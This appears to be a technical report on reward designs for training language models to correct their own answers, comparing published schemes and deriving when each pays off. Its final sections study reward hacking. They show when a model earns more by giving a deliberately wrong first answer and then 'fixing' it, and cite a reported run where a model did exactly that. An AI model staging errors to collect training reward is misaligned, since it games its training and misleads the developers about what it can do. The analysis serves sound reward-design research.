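# Rewarding a language model for improving on its own first answer

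## Two attempts at one question, and why rewarding only the final answer falls short

In research on large language models, self-correction means that a model revises an answer it has already given. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Users often ask a model to check its work, and an error it catches on a second look never reaches them. Since about 2024, several research groups have tried to train this skill directly with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

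Rewarding a model only for a correct final answer produces little revision. Many methods therefore also reward improvement from the first answer to the second, but a model can earn this extra reward by giving a bad first answer and then correcting it.

### The two-attempt setting

The model receives a question and writes a first attempt. It then receives a fixed instruction to look again and writes a second attempt, with the question and first attempt still in its context. The instruction is the same whether the first attempt was right or wrong. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, a Google DeepMind paper first released in 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) told the model that "There might be an error in the solution above" and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution.

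During training, a checker scores both attempts. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for a programming task it runs tests. The first attempt's score is r1 and the second's is r2, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. When the model is in use there is no checker, so it must work out whether anything needs changing from only the question and what it has already written. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, and it is harder than revising in response to a failed test or a user's complaint.

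In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a number n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the model must find the remainder of (n+2)(n+4)(n+6). In its first attempt, the model replaced the three factors with 4, 6 and 8, multiplied them to get 192, and stated that 192 leaves remainder 1. Since 7 × 27 is 189, the correct remainder is 3, so r1 = 0. After the instruction, the model set up the problem the same way but reduced the 8 to 1 before multiplying, got 24, and answered 3, so r2 = 1. This is a wrong-to-right flip. A right-to-wrong flip is the reverse, and in the other two outcomes both attempts are right or both are wrong. The instruction did not identify the faulty step, and the model needed no fact in the second attempt that it lacked in the first. Kumar and colleagues argue that models often have the knowledge a question requires but fail to use it, which is the case for training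 them to correct their own answers.

### Five measures of a second attempt

Kumar and colleagues report five figures for any model in this setting:

- accuracy at the first attempt;
- accuracy at the second attempt;
- the net gain, which is the second accuracy minus the first;
- the share of all problems with a wrong-to-right flip;
- the share of all problems with a right-to-wrong flip.

Only flips change accuracy, so the net gain always equals the fourth figure minus the fifth.

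Before any training for revision, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, was tested on 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics. It got 263 right (52.6%) at the first attempt and 207 (41.4%) at the second, a loss of 11.2 percentage points. At the second attempt it corrected 23 of its 237 wrong answers but changed 79 of its 263 right answers to wrong ones.

Shares of all problems can mislead, because a model that is usually right has few errors to fix and many good answers to lose. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, therefore also reports a recovery rate (the fraction of wrong first attempts that the second attempt repairs) and a harm rate (the fraction of right ones that it ruins). With p for first-attempt accuracy, the net gain is

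(1 − p) × recovery rate − p × harm rate.

For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the recovery rate was about 10% and the harm rate 30%. By the formula, accuracy stays the same when the recovery rate is p/(1 − p) times the harm rate. A model that is right 90% of the time on its first answer therefore has to fix wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils correct ones to keep the same accuracy.

Asking newer models to take a second look can still make their answers worse. Zhang ran 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on yes/no reading questions, school arithmetic and causal inference, and the second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. This count is rough because prompts and answer formats varied between combinations. The largest gain on the arithmetic problems is also somewhat suspect. Llama-3.1-8B rose by 25.5 points, fixing 381 errors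 and getting 44 previously correct answers wrong, but it started from 17.4%, a very low score for a model of its class on school arithmetic. A first pass with little room for working would explain both the low start and the large gain. A weak first attempt can make the second look good even without training that encourages this.

### Reinforcement learning on sampled answers

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model finished texts and adjusts it to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning needs no texts to copy, only a score. In its vocabulary the model, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, is the policy, written π, and the score is the reward. Training repeats one loop: sample an answer y to a question x, compute its reward r, and change the model's weights in the direction

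(r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x).

The second factor is the direction that makes the sampled answer more probable. Answers that score above the baseline b, such as the average reward, become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Averaged over many samples, this step follows the policy gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises expected reward fastest. The method can strengthen only behaviour that the model already samples occasionally, and it treats samples with the same reward alike, however the model arrived at them.

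When one sample contains two attempts, the designer must decide which score multiplies which tokens. The share of a reward that training assigns to a given part of the output is the credit of that part. A common scheme gives the tokens of the second attempt the weight r2 and those of the first attempt the weight

r1 + γ × r2,

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, sets how much of the second attempt's reward flows back to the first. At γ = 0 none does, and the first attempt stands or falls by its own score. At γ = 1 all of it does, so a wrong first attempt that precedes a right second one earns as much credit as a right first attempt that precedes a wrong second one. Kumar and colleagues used γ = 0 in their main experiments. So, in effect, did Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, who trained a model to verify its first attempt and revise only when the verification failed; they optimised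 each turn separately and found this crucial for stable training.

Most set-ups also subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an output and the probability a fixed reference model gives it. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. A coefficient β weights the penalty, and a small β keeps the policy from producing odd text that happens to score well.

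Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the general baseline with a comparison within a group of answers to the same question. The trainer samples the answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the group has eight samples with two attempts each, and three have a final score of 1 and five have 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each success gets a weight of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If one of the three successes corrected a wrong first attempt while the other two were right from the start, all three still get +1.29.

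### Collapse to no correction

That equal treatment is why rewarding only r2 falls short. Suppose one model answers 60% of training questions correctly at first, then fixes half of its errors and spoils none of its correct answers. Another answers 80% correctly at first and always repeats itself. Both finish at 80% and get the same reward, but only the first can revise its errors, a skill it could use on new questions it gets wrong. Kumar and colleagues use this to explain why reinforcement learning so often leads to collapse to no correction, where a model gives its best first attempt and then repeats it with little or no change. They compare it to a known problem in meta-learning (training a system to learn new tasks from a few examples), where the system memorises the training tasks and ignores the examples.

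The model's starting point makes training more likely to teach it to copy its first answer than to revise well. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on its first attempts and 41.4% on its revisions, so a model that only learned to copy its first answer would raise its second-attempt accuracy by 11.2 points without solving any problem it had missed the first time. Learning when to revise is a much subtler change, and it is rewarded only on the few questions where a revision helps. Copying also removes the variety in second attempts from which the model could learn to revise better.

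Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem. Kumar and colleagues sampled many two-attempt answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash and built training sets from them in two ways. The first, based on an earlier method called STaR, kept only the samples in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and went through three rounds of sampling and training. The second, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with separately sampled right ones to look like corrections. They also tried each method with added examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. All figures are percentages of the 500 MATH problems.

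| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

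The best result is a gain of 1.8 points, from 27 problems fixed and 18 spoiled. A fair coin tossed 45 times splits at least that unevenly more than a fifth of the time, so the gain may be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement over the base model comes from spoiling fewer correct answers; the share of errors fixed barely changes. The last row shows complete collapse, with no answer changing from wrong to right or right to wrong on 500 problems.

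Supervised training had a second fault, which Kumar and colleagues call distribution shift. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, where they trained models to notice and fix artificial errors inserted into chains of reasoning. Performance did not improve significantly even on simple synthetic tasks, and when a model did catch its own error, it often repeated it. They attribute the failure to the difference between artificial errors and those a model makes unprompted, a difference that persisted even when the artificial errors covered the natural ones well.

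Reinforcement learning removes distribution shift, since the model practises on its own current mistakes, but it does not remove collapse. Kumar and colleagues ran plain reinforcement learning with a reward for only the second attempt, expecting the gap in accuracy between attempts to widen. Instead, accuracy rose at both attempts, the gap stayed the same, and the model changed its answer at the second attempt less and less often. The first attempt improved without its own reward, presumably because the same weights produce both attempts, so whatever makes the model better at solving a problem on the second also helps on the first. A run with a higher γ of 0.8 and a modest bonus for improvement collapsed in the same way.

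Jiang and colleagues saw the collapse again on an open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. During plain two-attempt training, the proportion of second answers that differed from the first fell sharply. The trained model's second answers were still more accurate than its first, scoring 64.0% against 62.1% on 500 MATH problems. Llama3-8B-Instruct, trained the same way, went from 33.3% to 35.4%. Before training, both models had lost accuracy when they revised their answers. So a model that almost never changes its answer can still gain about two points on the second attempt, provided that the few changes it makes are mostly corrections.

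Training a model on single answers also makes its answers less varied when it is asked to try again. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the percentage of distinct answers that models give over repeated attempts, before and after such training. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for one model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion. The size of the drop varied considerably with the algorithm and the size of the model.

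### How rarely correction happens unprompted

This kind of training typically used to start from a model like Gemini 1.5 Flash, which changed its answers too freely. By 2026 it often started from a reasoning model, which has already been through reinforcement learning and writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that most of their reflection after a first candidate answer reaffirms that answer.

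In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how rarely models correct their own wrong answers, including during training. They appended the word "Wait" to the output of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that answers questions about images, to make it reconsider. Accuracy went from 79.8% to 79.9%, with 0.3% of samples going from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. With "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", no sample was corrected and 0.3% went from right to wrong. The starting score matches the model's result on MathVista, which they tested with 1,000 questions. If these figures come from that test, 0.3% is three questions. Reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged correction raised the share of wrong-to-right changes only to somewhat below 1%. When they rewarded only the second answer, with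 1 or 0, accuracy before and after correction stayed nearly identical throughout training. Both attempts were in a single response, separated by a special marker, so the result extends the finding of Kumar and colleagues to a different format and a newer model.

Some reasoning models are less rigid. In Zhang's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fixed 301 of 2,246 answers on causal inference and made 50 correct ones wrong. But when flips are as rare as Ding and colleagues found, the policy gradient has almost no corrections to reinforce. At a rate of 0.3%, spread evenly over questions, only about one in forty groups of eight samples would contain a correction, and a reward for the final answer would give that correction no more than a sample that was right from the start.

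A progress bonus based on the difference between r2 and r1 would increase the reward for correction. But it could also encourage wrong first attempts, since the model writes both attempts and can only correct an answer that starts out wrong. The reward therefore needs to favour correction without encouraging the model to make mistakes first.

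## How rewards for improvement are written

A reward for improvement has to depend on both r1 and r2, the scores of the first and second answers. Designers have written it as a progress bonus, which is the difference between the two scores multiplied by a constant α, as a table with a fixed reward for each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers, and as a flat bonus for any second score above the first. These forms can overlap. One published table is equivalent to a progress bonus with a small α. Two versions of that table differ in whether a correct first answer raises or lowers the total reward.

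### The progress bonus

Kumar and colleagues use a progress bonus in the second stage of SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), their two-stage training method. Without the bonus, that stage rewards r1 + r2, minus a KL penalty on each attempt with β = 0.01, and this sum still allows collapse to no correction. To make correction more attractive, they add α × (r2 − r1) to the second attempt's reward, with α = 10. With γ = 0, each attempt earns only its own reward:

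- first attempt: r1
- second attempt: r2 + 10 × (r2 − r1)

The difference in brackets is 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, −1 when a right answer becomes wrong and 0 when the score stays the same. With α = 10, a second attempt earns 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong and −10 for making a right one wrong. Kumar and colleagues say that α should ideally be larger than 1, so that flips between right and wrong dominate the reward.

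Averaged over many questions, the bonus equals α times the net gain. For the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, this average would be −1.12, compared with 0 for a model that always repeated its first answer, so at first the bonus also favours copying. It favours revising only once the model corrects more answers than it makes wrong, which is one reason to improve the second attempts before adding the bonus.

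Once the model has written its first attempt, r1 is fixed. A right second attempt then earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was wrong (11 against 0) or right (1 against −10). The term −10 × r1 is the same for every possible second attempt, so on average it adds nothing to the policy gradient for the second attempt's tokens. With γ = 0, the bonus therefore acts on the second attempt much like an eleven-fold reward for getting it right. It makes the second attempt count for more than the first and reduces the relative effect of the KL penalty, but it does not change which second attempt scores best.

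### Transition tables

With a progress bonus, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong second attempt is always the same, whether the first attempt was right or wrong. A transition table lets the designer set the reward separately for each of the four combinations of first and second results.

Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, trained models that answer questions about images. Each response contains a first solution, a reflection on it and a second solution. The reflection earns 0.5 if it turns a wrong answer right, 0.25 if it keeps a right answer right, 0 if a wrong answer stays wrong and −0.25 if it makes a right answer wrong. These scores are meant to make reflection useful rather than a formality. A right first solution earns a separate 0.5. Regardless of correctness, a response can also earn 0.5 for the correct overall format, 0.25 for marking off the reflection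 properly and up to 0.1 for length. The length reward peaks when the whole response is twice as long as the original one, because models may pad their reflections to earn more.

With the 0.5 for a right first solution added to the reflection reward, the total is 0.75 if both solutions are right, 0.5 if only the second is right, 0.25 if only the first is right, and 0 if both are wrong.

Ding and colleagues give different figures for a reward they credit to Wan et al. (2025), evidently the same paper: 1.0 for wrong-right, 0.75 for right-right, 0 for wrong-wrong and −0.25 for right-wrong. These are exactly the totals that result if the separate 0.5 goes to a right second solution instead of a right first one. That explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but the two versions do reward different things. In the notation used for the progress bonus, they are:

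- as Wan and colleagues define it: 0.5 × r2 + 0.25 × r1
- as Ding and colleagues define it: r2 − 0.25 × r1, which equals 0.75 × r2 + 0.25 × (r2 − r1)

The second formula is a progress bonus with α = 0.25 plus a slightly reduced reward for the final answer. A correct first attempt adds 0.25 to the total in the first formula and subtracts 0.25 in the second.

Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, penalize every revision. Their model writes an answer and then a critique that ends in a verdict of true or false, and it revises only if the verdict is false. In a pilot study of four reasoning models, they found that over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was right, and they wanted to discourage such revisions. The revision reward is −0.1 for correcting a wrong answer, −0.3 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, −0.5 for revising a right answer,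 whether or not it stays right, and 0 for not revising. A right final answer adds 1.

The published rewards do not quite match the reasons given for them. Han and colleagues set out to reward successful corrections, but their reward for one is negative until the final-answer reward is added, which brings the total to 0.9. They also say that ruining a right answer should carry a larger penalty than revising it needlessly, but they set both penalties to 0.5. Only the final-answer reward separates the two, giving totals of 0.5 for the needless revision and −0.5 for the harmful one.

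If a model is certain its first answer is wrong, stopping earns 0, while revising earns 0.9 with probability p and −0.3 otherwise, so revising has the higher expected reward when p is above 25%. But a model is rarely certain. Suppose it would fix half of its wrong answers and never spoil a right one. Revising a right answer lowers the reward by 0.5, so revising is then better only if the first answer has less than a 37.5% chance of being right.

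Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, work on scientific questions in which simulated feedback from a user comes between the two attempts. The feedback challenges the first answer, asks neutrally for a check, or affirms the answer, and the trainer picks one of these at random so that the model cannot rely on the user's tone. Each outcome has a name and a payment:

- correction (wrong-right): +1.0
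- robustness (right-right): +0.6
- boundary (wrong-wrong): −0.1
- sycophancy (right-wrong): −1.0

The correction reward and the sycophancy penalty are the largest because those outcomes determine whether the exchange helped or did harm. The robustness reward is smaller because Xu and colleagues consider keeping a right answer desirable but less informative than fixing a wrong one. The boundary penalty is small because a persistent error usually reflects the limits of the model's knowledge, and a heavy penalty could teach it to change answers blindly.

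Sycophancy normally means favoring a user's opinion over the truth. In this table the label depends only on the two scores, so a model that abandons a right answer after the user has praised it also counts as sycophantic. The trainer also assigns rewards to some second attempts that the model never finished. To save time, it closes a batch when 75% of the samples are complete and sets each missing second answer equal to the first. Those samples get a reward of 0.6 if the first answer was right and −0.1 if it was wrong.

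Unlike the progress bonus, this table widens the reward gap between a right and a wrong second attempt when the first attempt is right. The gap is 1.6 after a right first attempt and 1.1 after a wrong one. Revising therefore earns more reward than copying the first answer only if the model fixes more than about 1.45 answers for every one it spoils. Under a progress bonus with any α, the model breaks even at one fix per spoiled answer.

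### A yes-or-no bonus on graded scores

Many tasks have no simple right or wrong answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model to write code that redraws a chart from an image. A program runs the first attempt, and the model sees the resulting picture, or the error message if the code failed, before it revises. This is therefore not intrinsic self-correction. The main part of the score compares the chart's type, layout, text and colours with the original and runs from 0 to 1. The reward for the two attempts together is

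r2 + w1 × r1 + η × [r2 > r1],

where the last bracket is 1 if the second score is higher than the first and 0 otherwise. The first-attempt weight w1 sets how much the first score counts, and η (eta) is the size of the bonus. Tang and colleagues write w1 as γ, although it is not a discount factor. They tried η = 0.1 with w1 = 0 and with w1 = 0.5, and their best set-up had both at 0.

The bonus is the same size for any improvement, however small. With w1 = 0, a chart that goes from 0.80 to 0.81 gets a reward of 0.91, while one that scores 0.90 both times gets 0.90. With w1 = 0.5, the first gets 1.31 and the second gets 1.35. When Tang and colleagues built examples of revision for supervised training, they kept only those whose second score beat the first by at least 0.02, the smallest difference at which they could reliably see an improvement. The bonus has no such threshold, so it also rewards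 changes too small to see.

A strict comparison is also unreliable if the score is noisy, because an unchanged answer could earn the yes-or-no bonus by luck. Tang and colleagues used a large model's rating of the chart as a second score, and it varied enough between runs that they counted an improvement in their evaluations only if it reached 10%. They avoided this problem in their comparison of reward settings by leaving the model's ratings out.

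### What each scheme pays for the four outcomes

The table lists the rewards for scores of 0 and 1 and leaves out format, length and KL terms. Tang and colleagues use a graded score, which the table treats as all or nothing.

| Reward | Wrong-right | Right-right | Wrong-wrong | Right-wrong | Tokens that earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | depends on γ |
| Kumar and colleagues, α = 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 | −10 | second attempt |
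| Wan and colleagues, own definition | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | both attempts |
| Ding and colleagues, their version of that table | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | both attempts |
| Han and colleagues, model revises | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | both attempts |
| Han and colleagues, model stops | – | 1 | 0 | – | whole output |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.0 | mainly the second |
| Tang and colleagues, η = 0.1, w1 = 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | both attempts |
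| Tang and colleagues, η = 0.1, w1 = 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | both attempts |

Wrong-right gets a higher reward than right-right in the schemes of Kumar and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, in the version Ding and colleagues used, and in Tang and colleagues' scheme with w1 = 0. Right-right gets the higher reward under Wan and colleagues' own definition and in Tang and colleagues' scheme with w1 = 0.5. In Han and colleagues' scheme, the order depends on what the model does after a right first answer. Stopping there gets 1 and needlessly revising the answer gets 0.5, while correcting a wrong answer gets 0.9. Whether a higher reward for wrong-right gives a model any reason to start badly also depends on how the first attempt is rewarded, which the last column shows. Kumar and colleagues reward it only for r1.

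The rows use different scales, but GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so only the relative spacing of a row's values matters. The 11 in the second row therefore does not make that bonus eleven times as strong as one in a table that tops out at 1. In the earlier group of eight samples, with one correction, two answers right both times and five wrong both times, a final-answer reward gave each of the three successes +1.29. Ding and colleagues' version gives the correction +1.68 and the other two successes +1.07 each. Wan and colleagues' definition gives the correction +0.76 and the other two successes +1.51 each, so training reinforces the correction only half as strongly as an answer that was right from the start.

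### More than two attempts and partial scores

With three or more attempts, the progress bonus can be extended by rewarding attempt j for its gain over the previous one, α × (rj − rj−1). The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the total bonus is α × (last score − first score). A model that goes from right to wrong and back to right loses α and then regains it, for a total of 0.

A yes-or-no bonus applied at every step does not cancel in this way. The model that lost a right answer and recovered it would receive η once, while one that was right all three times would receive no bonus. Splitting an improvement into smaller steps also earns a larger total bonus. Going from 0.80 to 0.85 to 0.90 earns the bonus twice, while going straight to 0.90 and staying there earns it once.

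Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, pay for gains within one long chain of thought. They split the chain into episodes, which are stretches of reasoning that end where the model breaks off with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". An episode often ends without an answer, so there may be no score to compare. Instead they ask how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it had to stop thinking at that point. With J for that probability, the gain of episode j is

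J after episode j − J before episode j.

The training objective is the reward for the final answer plus α times the sum of these gains. A failed approach that steers the model towards the right one raises J, so it produces a positive gain even if the episode never reaches a better answer. A bonus based on r would be zero until the answer itself became right.

To estimate J in the version that trains on selected examples, Qu and colleagues cut the chain after each episode, tell the model that its time is up and sample 20 answers. When the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of 0.11, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.16, so the measured gain of a single episode is noisy. They keep the chain up to the point where the summed gains are highest, if the answer from there is right. This removes unproductive reflection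 at the end.

The reinforcement learning version cuts the chain after a random number of episodes and samples several continuations from that point. Half of them answer at once, and half go on thinking. If one in four of the immediate answers is right, against three in four of those given after more thinking, then comparing rewards within the group favours further thinking by 0.5. That difference is the gain, so this method doesn't need to estimate J separately.

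The same arithmetic applies to partial credit, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. Kumar and colleagues gave a program a score of 1 only if it passed every test, so a revision that raised the number of tests passed from four to nine out of ten earned nothing. The invented example below has three attempts at one programming task, which pass 4, 7 and 10 tests out of 10. It also assumes that the chance of ending with a correct program is 0.2 before the first attempt, then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 after the first, second and third attempts.

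| What the gain measures | Gain at attempt 1 | Gain at attempt 2 | Gain at attempt 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests passed (0, 0, 1) | – | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Fraction of tests passed (0.4, 0.7, 1.0) | – | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of ending right (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.7 |

With α = 1, the final-answer reward of 1 brings the totals to 2, 1.6 and 1.7. The all-or-nothing score gives the second attempt no credit, although it fixed three tests. The other two measures reward the second attempt as much as the third. How much this matters depends on which tokens receive the reward. Qu and colleagues note that the gains can be assigned to the tokens of each episode separately or to the whole chain as one sum. They chose the single sum because it fits existing training code, but it no longer shows which episode produced the improvement.

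The measured benefit over ordinary GRPO is small. Qu and colleagues tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters on five sets of maths problems, with 20 samples per problem. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, average accuracy was 54.5% before the extra training, 55.0% after GRPO with a final-answer reward and 55.9% after training with the gains added. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 44.9%, 46.0% and 47.1%. They correctly describe the improvement as two to three times that of GRPO, but the two methods differ by only about one percentage point for each model. Large gains were unlikely because both models had already benefited from reinforcement learning, directly or through distillation.

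Qu and colleagues also reward the first episode, with a gain equal to J after it minus J before any thinking. A weak first episode lowers its own gain but leaves the next one more room to improve, and the two effects cancel in the sum. A bonus that starts at the second attempt and subtracts r1 has no term for the first attempt's own gain, so a lower first score raises the sum.

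## When the arithmetic pays for a weak first answer

A bonus that subtracts r1 rewards a model for lowering r1 only if the bonus is credited to the tokens of the first attempt. The strength of that incentive depends on α, the discount factor γ, and how often the model gets the second answer right after a bad first one. The calculations below are this report's own derivations from the published formulas, except where an argument is attributed to a named paper.

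### The threshold when the second answer is fixed

With the progress bonus of Kumar and colleagues, the discounted credit of the first attempt is

r1 + γ × [r2 + α × (r2 − r1)] = (1 − γα) × r1 + γ(1 + α) × r2.

The first score raises the total reward directly and lowers it through the bonus. With r2 fixed, the sign of 1 − γα determines the net effect. When γα is below 1, a right first attempt earns more than a wrong one. When γα is exactly 1, the first score makes no difference, and when γα is above 1, a wrong first attempt earns more.

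| α | γ | γα | Wrong-right | Right-right | Wrong-wrong | Right-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 0 | −9 |

If the discount factor γ is high enough, the first attempt earns more when a wrong answer is followed by a right one than when both answers are right. The larger the bonus α, the lower this threshold. With α = 10, any γ above 0.1 is enough. At γ = 1, the first attempt earns 11 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, and 2 for two right answers.

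Kumar and colleagues saw collapse in a run with γ = 0.8 and α = 1. That setting is below the threshold, and a right first answer keeps a small advantage of 0.2 (second row). The collapse is therefore not evidence about whether a model would learn to start badly under a stronger bonus. Their main runs used γ = 0, which is at the safe end of the table.

The safety of those runs depends on more than the reward formula. Maximising the sum of both attempts' rewards, including the bonus, with α = 10 leads to the outcome in the last row. Copying the formula and that α into a trainer that gives one reward to the whole output has the same effect.

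With graded scores, the first answer's credit is linear in its score, r1. At α = 10 and γ = 1, lowering r1 by 0.1 raises the credit by 0.9, so a first attempt earns the most credit when it scores 0.

At the usual setting of β = 0.01, the KL penalty does little to prevent weak first answers. Suppose the reference model would give a particular wrong answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the trained model learns to give it every time. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2, so the penalty is only 0.09, against a reward gain of 9. Cancelling that gain would take a divergence of 900.

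### When the second answer is uncertain

A model that starts badly may fail to recover. Let p be the chance of a right second answer after a deliberately wrong first one, and q the chance after a right first one. Under the progress bonus, the expected credit of a wrong start is γ(1 + α) × p, and that of a right start is (1 − γα) + γ(1 + α) × q. The wrong start pays when

p > q − (γα − 1) / (γ(1 + α)).

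With α = 10 and γ = 1, the fraction is 9/11, or about 0.82. A model that always keeps a right answer (q = 1) then gets a higher expected reward from a wrong first answer than from a right one if it can correct it more than 18% of the time.

The same comparison works for a transition table. In the version Ding and colleagues used, a wrong first answer earns 1.0 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages p. A right one earns 0.75 with probability q and −0.25 otherwise, which averages q − 0.25. So a wrong first answer earns more on average when p > q − 0.25. In Wan and colleagues' table, a wrong first answer averages 0.5p and a right one averages 0.25 + 0.5q, so the wrong one earns more when p > q + 0.5.

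The table below gives the condition for several schemes, assuming the reward reaches the first attempt. The last column shows the p a model needs when q is 0.95.

| Reward | A weak start pays when | Needed p if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, γ = 1 | p > q | 0.95 |
| Progress bonus, α = 10, γ = 1 | p > q − 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Progress bonus, α = 1, γ = 0.8 | p > q + 0.125 | impossible |
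| Table as Ding and colleagues used it | p > q − 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Table as Wan and colleagues define it | p > q + 0.5 | impossible |

Even below the γα threshold, a weak first answer can earn more reward if q is low, meaning that the model often spoils right answers when asked to look again. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept only 70% of its right answers before training. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, such a model would earn more reward from a weak first answer if it recovered more than 82.5% of the time. That is conceivable for a deliberate error, because the model is told that there might be a mistake and the mistake is obvious.

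The same model illustrates how harsh the α = 10 bonus is at γ = 1. Its recovery rate was about 10%, so a wrong start would earn 1.1 on average. A right start would earn −1.3, because the 30% of right answers that it spoiled would cost 9 each. In general, whenever q is below 82%, a right start has a negative expected credit, and being wrong both times, which earns 0, would be better. (The two rates come from different questions, and the ones it got wrong were presumably harder, so this is only a rough guide to what it would do on any single question.)

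### Why recovery is easy after a staged error

Recovery rates such as Gemini's 10% measure recovery from genuine errors, where the model did not find the answer the first time. But a model that reasons at length before answering has often worked out the correct answer by the time it has to state one, and it can deliberately state a wrong one instead. The second attempt then has the correct working in its context and only needs to copy the result, so p and q are both close to 1 and the condition p > q − 0.25 easily holds. Ding and colleagues describe this behavior in the run where the exploit appeared. The model reasoned correctly, gave a wrong first answer, and then made a trivial correction.

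A model can earn more reward by saving its best answer for second, even when it is unsure that answer is right. Suppose its best candidate is right with probability c, and another candidate is right with a smaller probability e. Under the table that Ding and colleagues used, the reward is r2 − 0.25 × r1. Giving the best candidate twice earns 0.75 × c on average, while giving the other candidate first and the best one second earns c − 0.25 × e, which is higher because c exceeds e. The model therefore only needs to rank its candidates, and its final accuracy is c either way.

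A model can also learn to give weak first answers without planning to. When it makes a genuine mistake and repairs it, the sample receives a high reward, and if that reward covers the whole output, the update also makes the wrong first answer more likely. Ding and colleagues point out this conflict. It exists to some degree even when the reward depends only on the final answer, but in that case a right first answer followed by a right second one receives just as much. A reward table that gives more for wrong-right favours the wrong first answer.

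On easy questions, GRPO strengthens the incentive to give a weak first answer. Suppose all eight samples in a group end with the right answer, but one of them started with a wrong answer and corrected it. A reward for the final answer alone gives every sample a weight of zero. Under the table that Ding and colleagues used, the seven samples that were right from the start earn 0.75 and the corrected one earns 1.0, so their weights after normalisation are −0.38 and +2.65. Shrinking the bonus does not help in such a group. If the correction earned 0.751 instead of 1.0, the normalised weights would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Even a small bonus is therefore the only signal on the questions where the model can most easily stage a correction.

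### Yes-or-no bonuses

Tang and colleagues tested a flat bonus that adds η = 0.1 to r2 + w1 × r1 whenever r2 exceeds r1. When w1 is 0, the model gets the same extra 0.1 for a better second chart whether the first failed to run or was slightly off.

Giving the first score a weight of w1 = 0.5 changes this but does not remove the incentive. Suppose a model can reliably produce a chart that scores 0.90. If it does so twice, it earns 0.90 + 0.45 = 1.35. If it lowers the first score by an amount d and then delivers the 0.90 chart, it loses 0.5 × d and gains 0.1. The trade pays for any d below 0.2:

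| First score | Second score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.445 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

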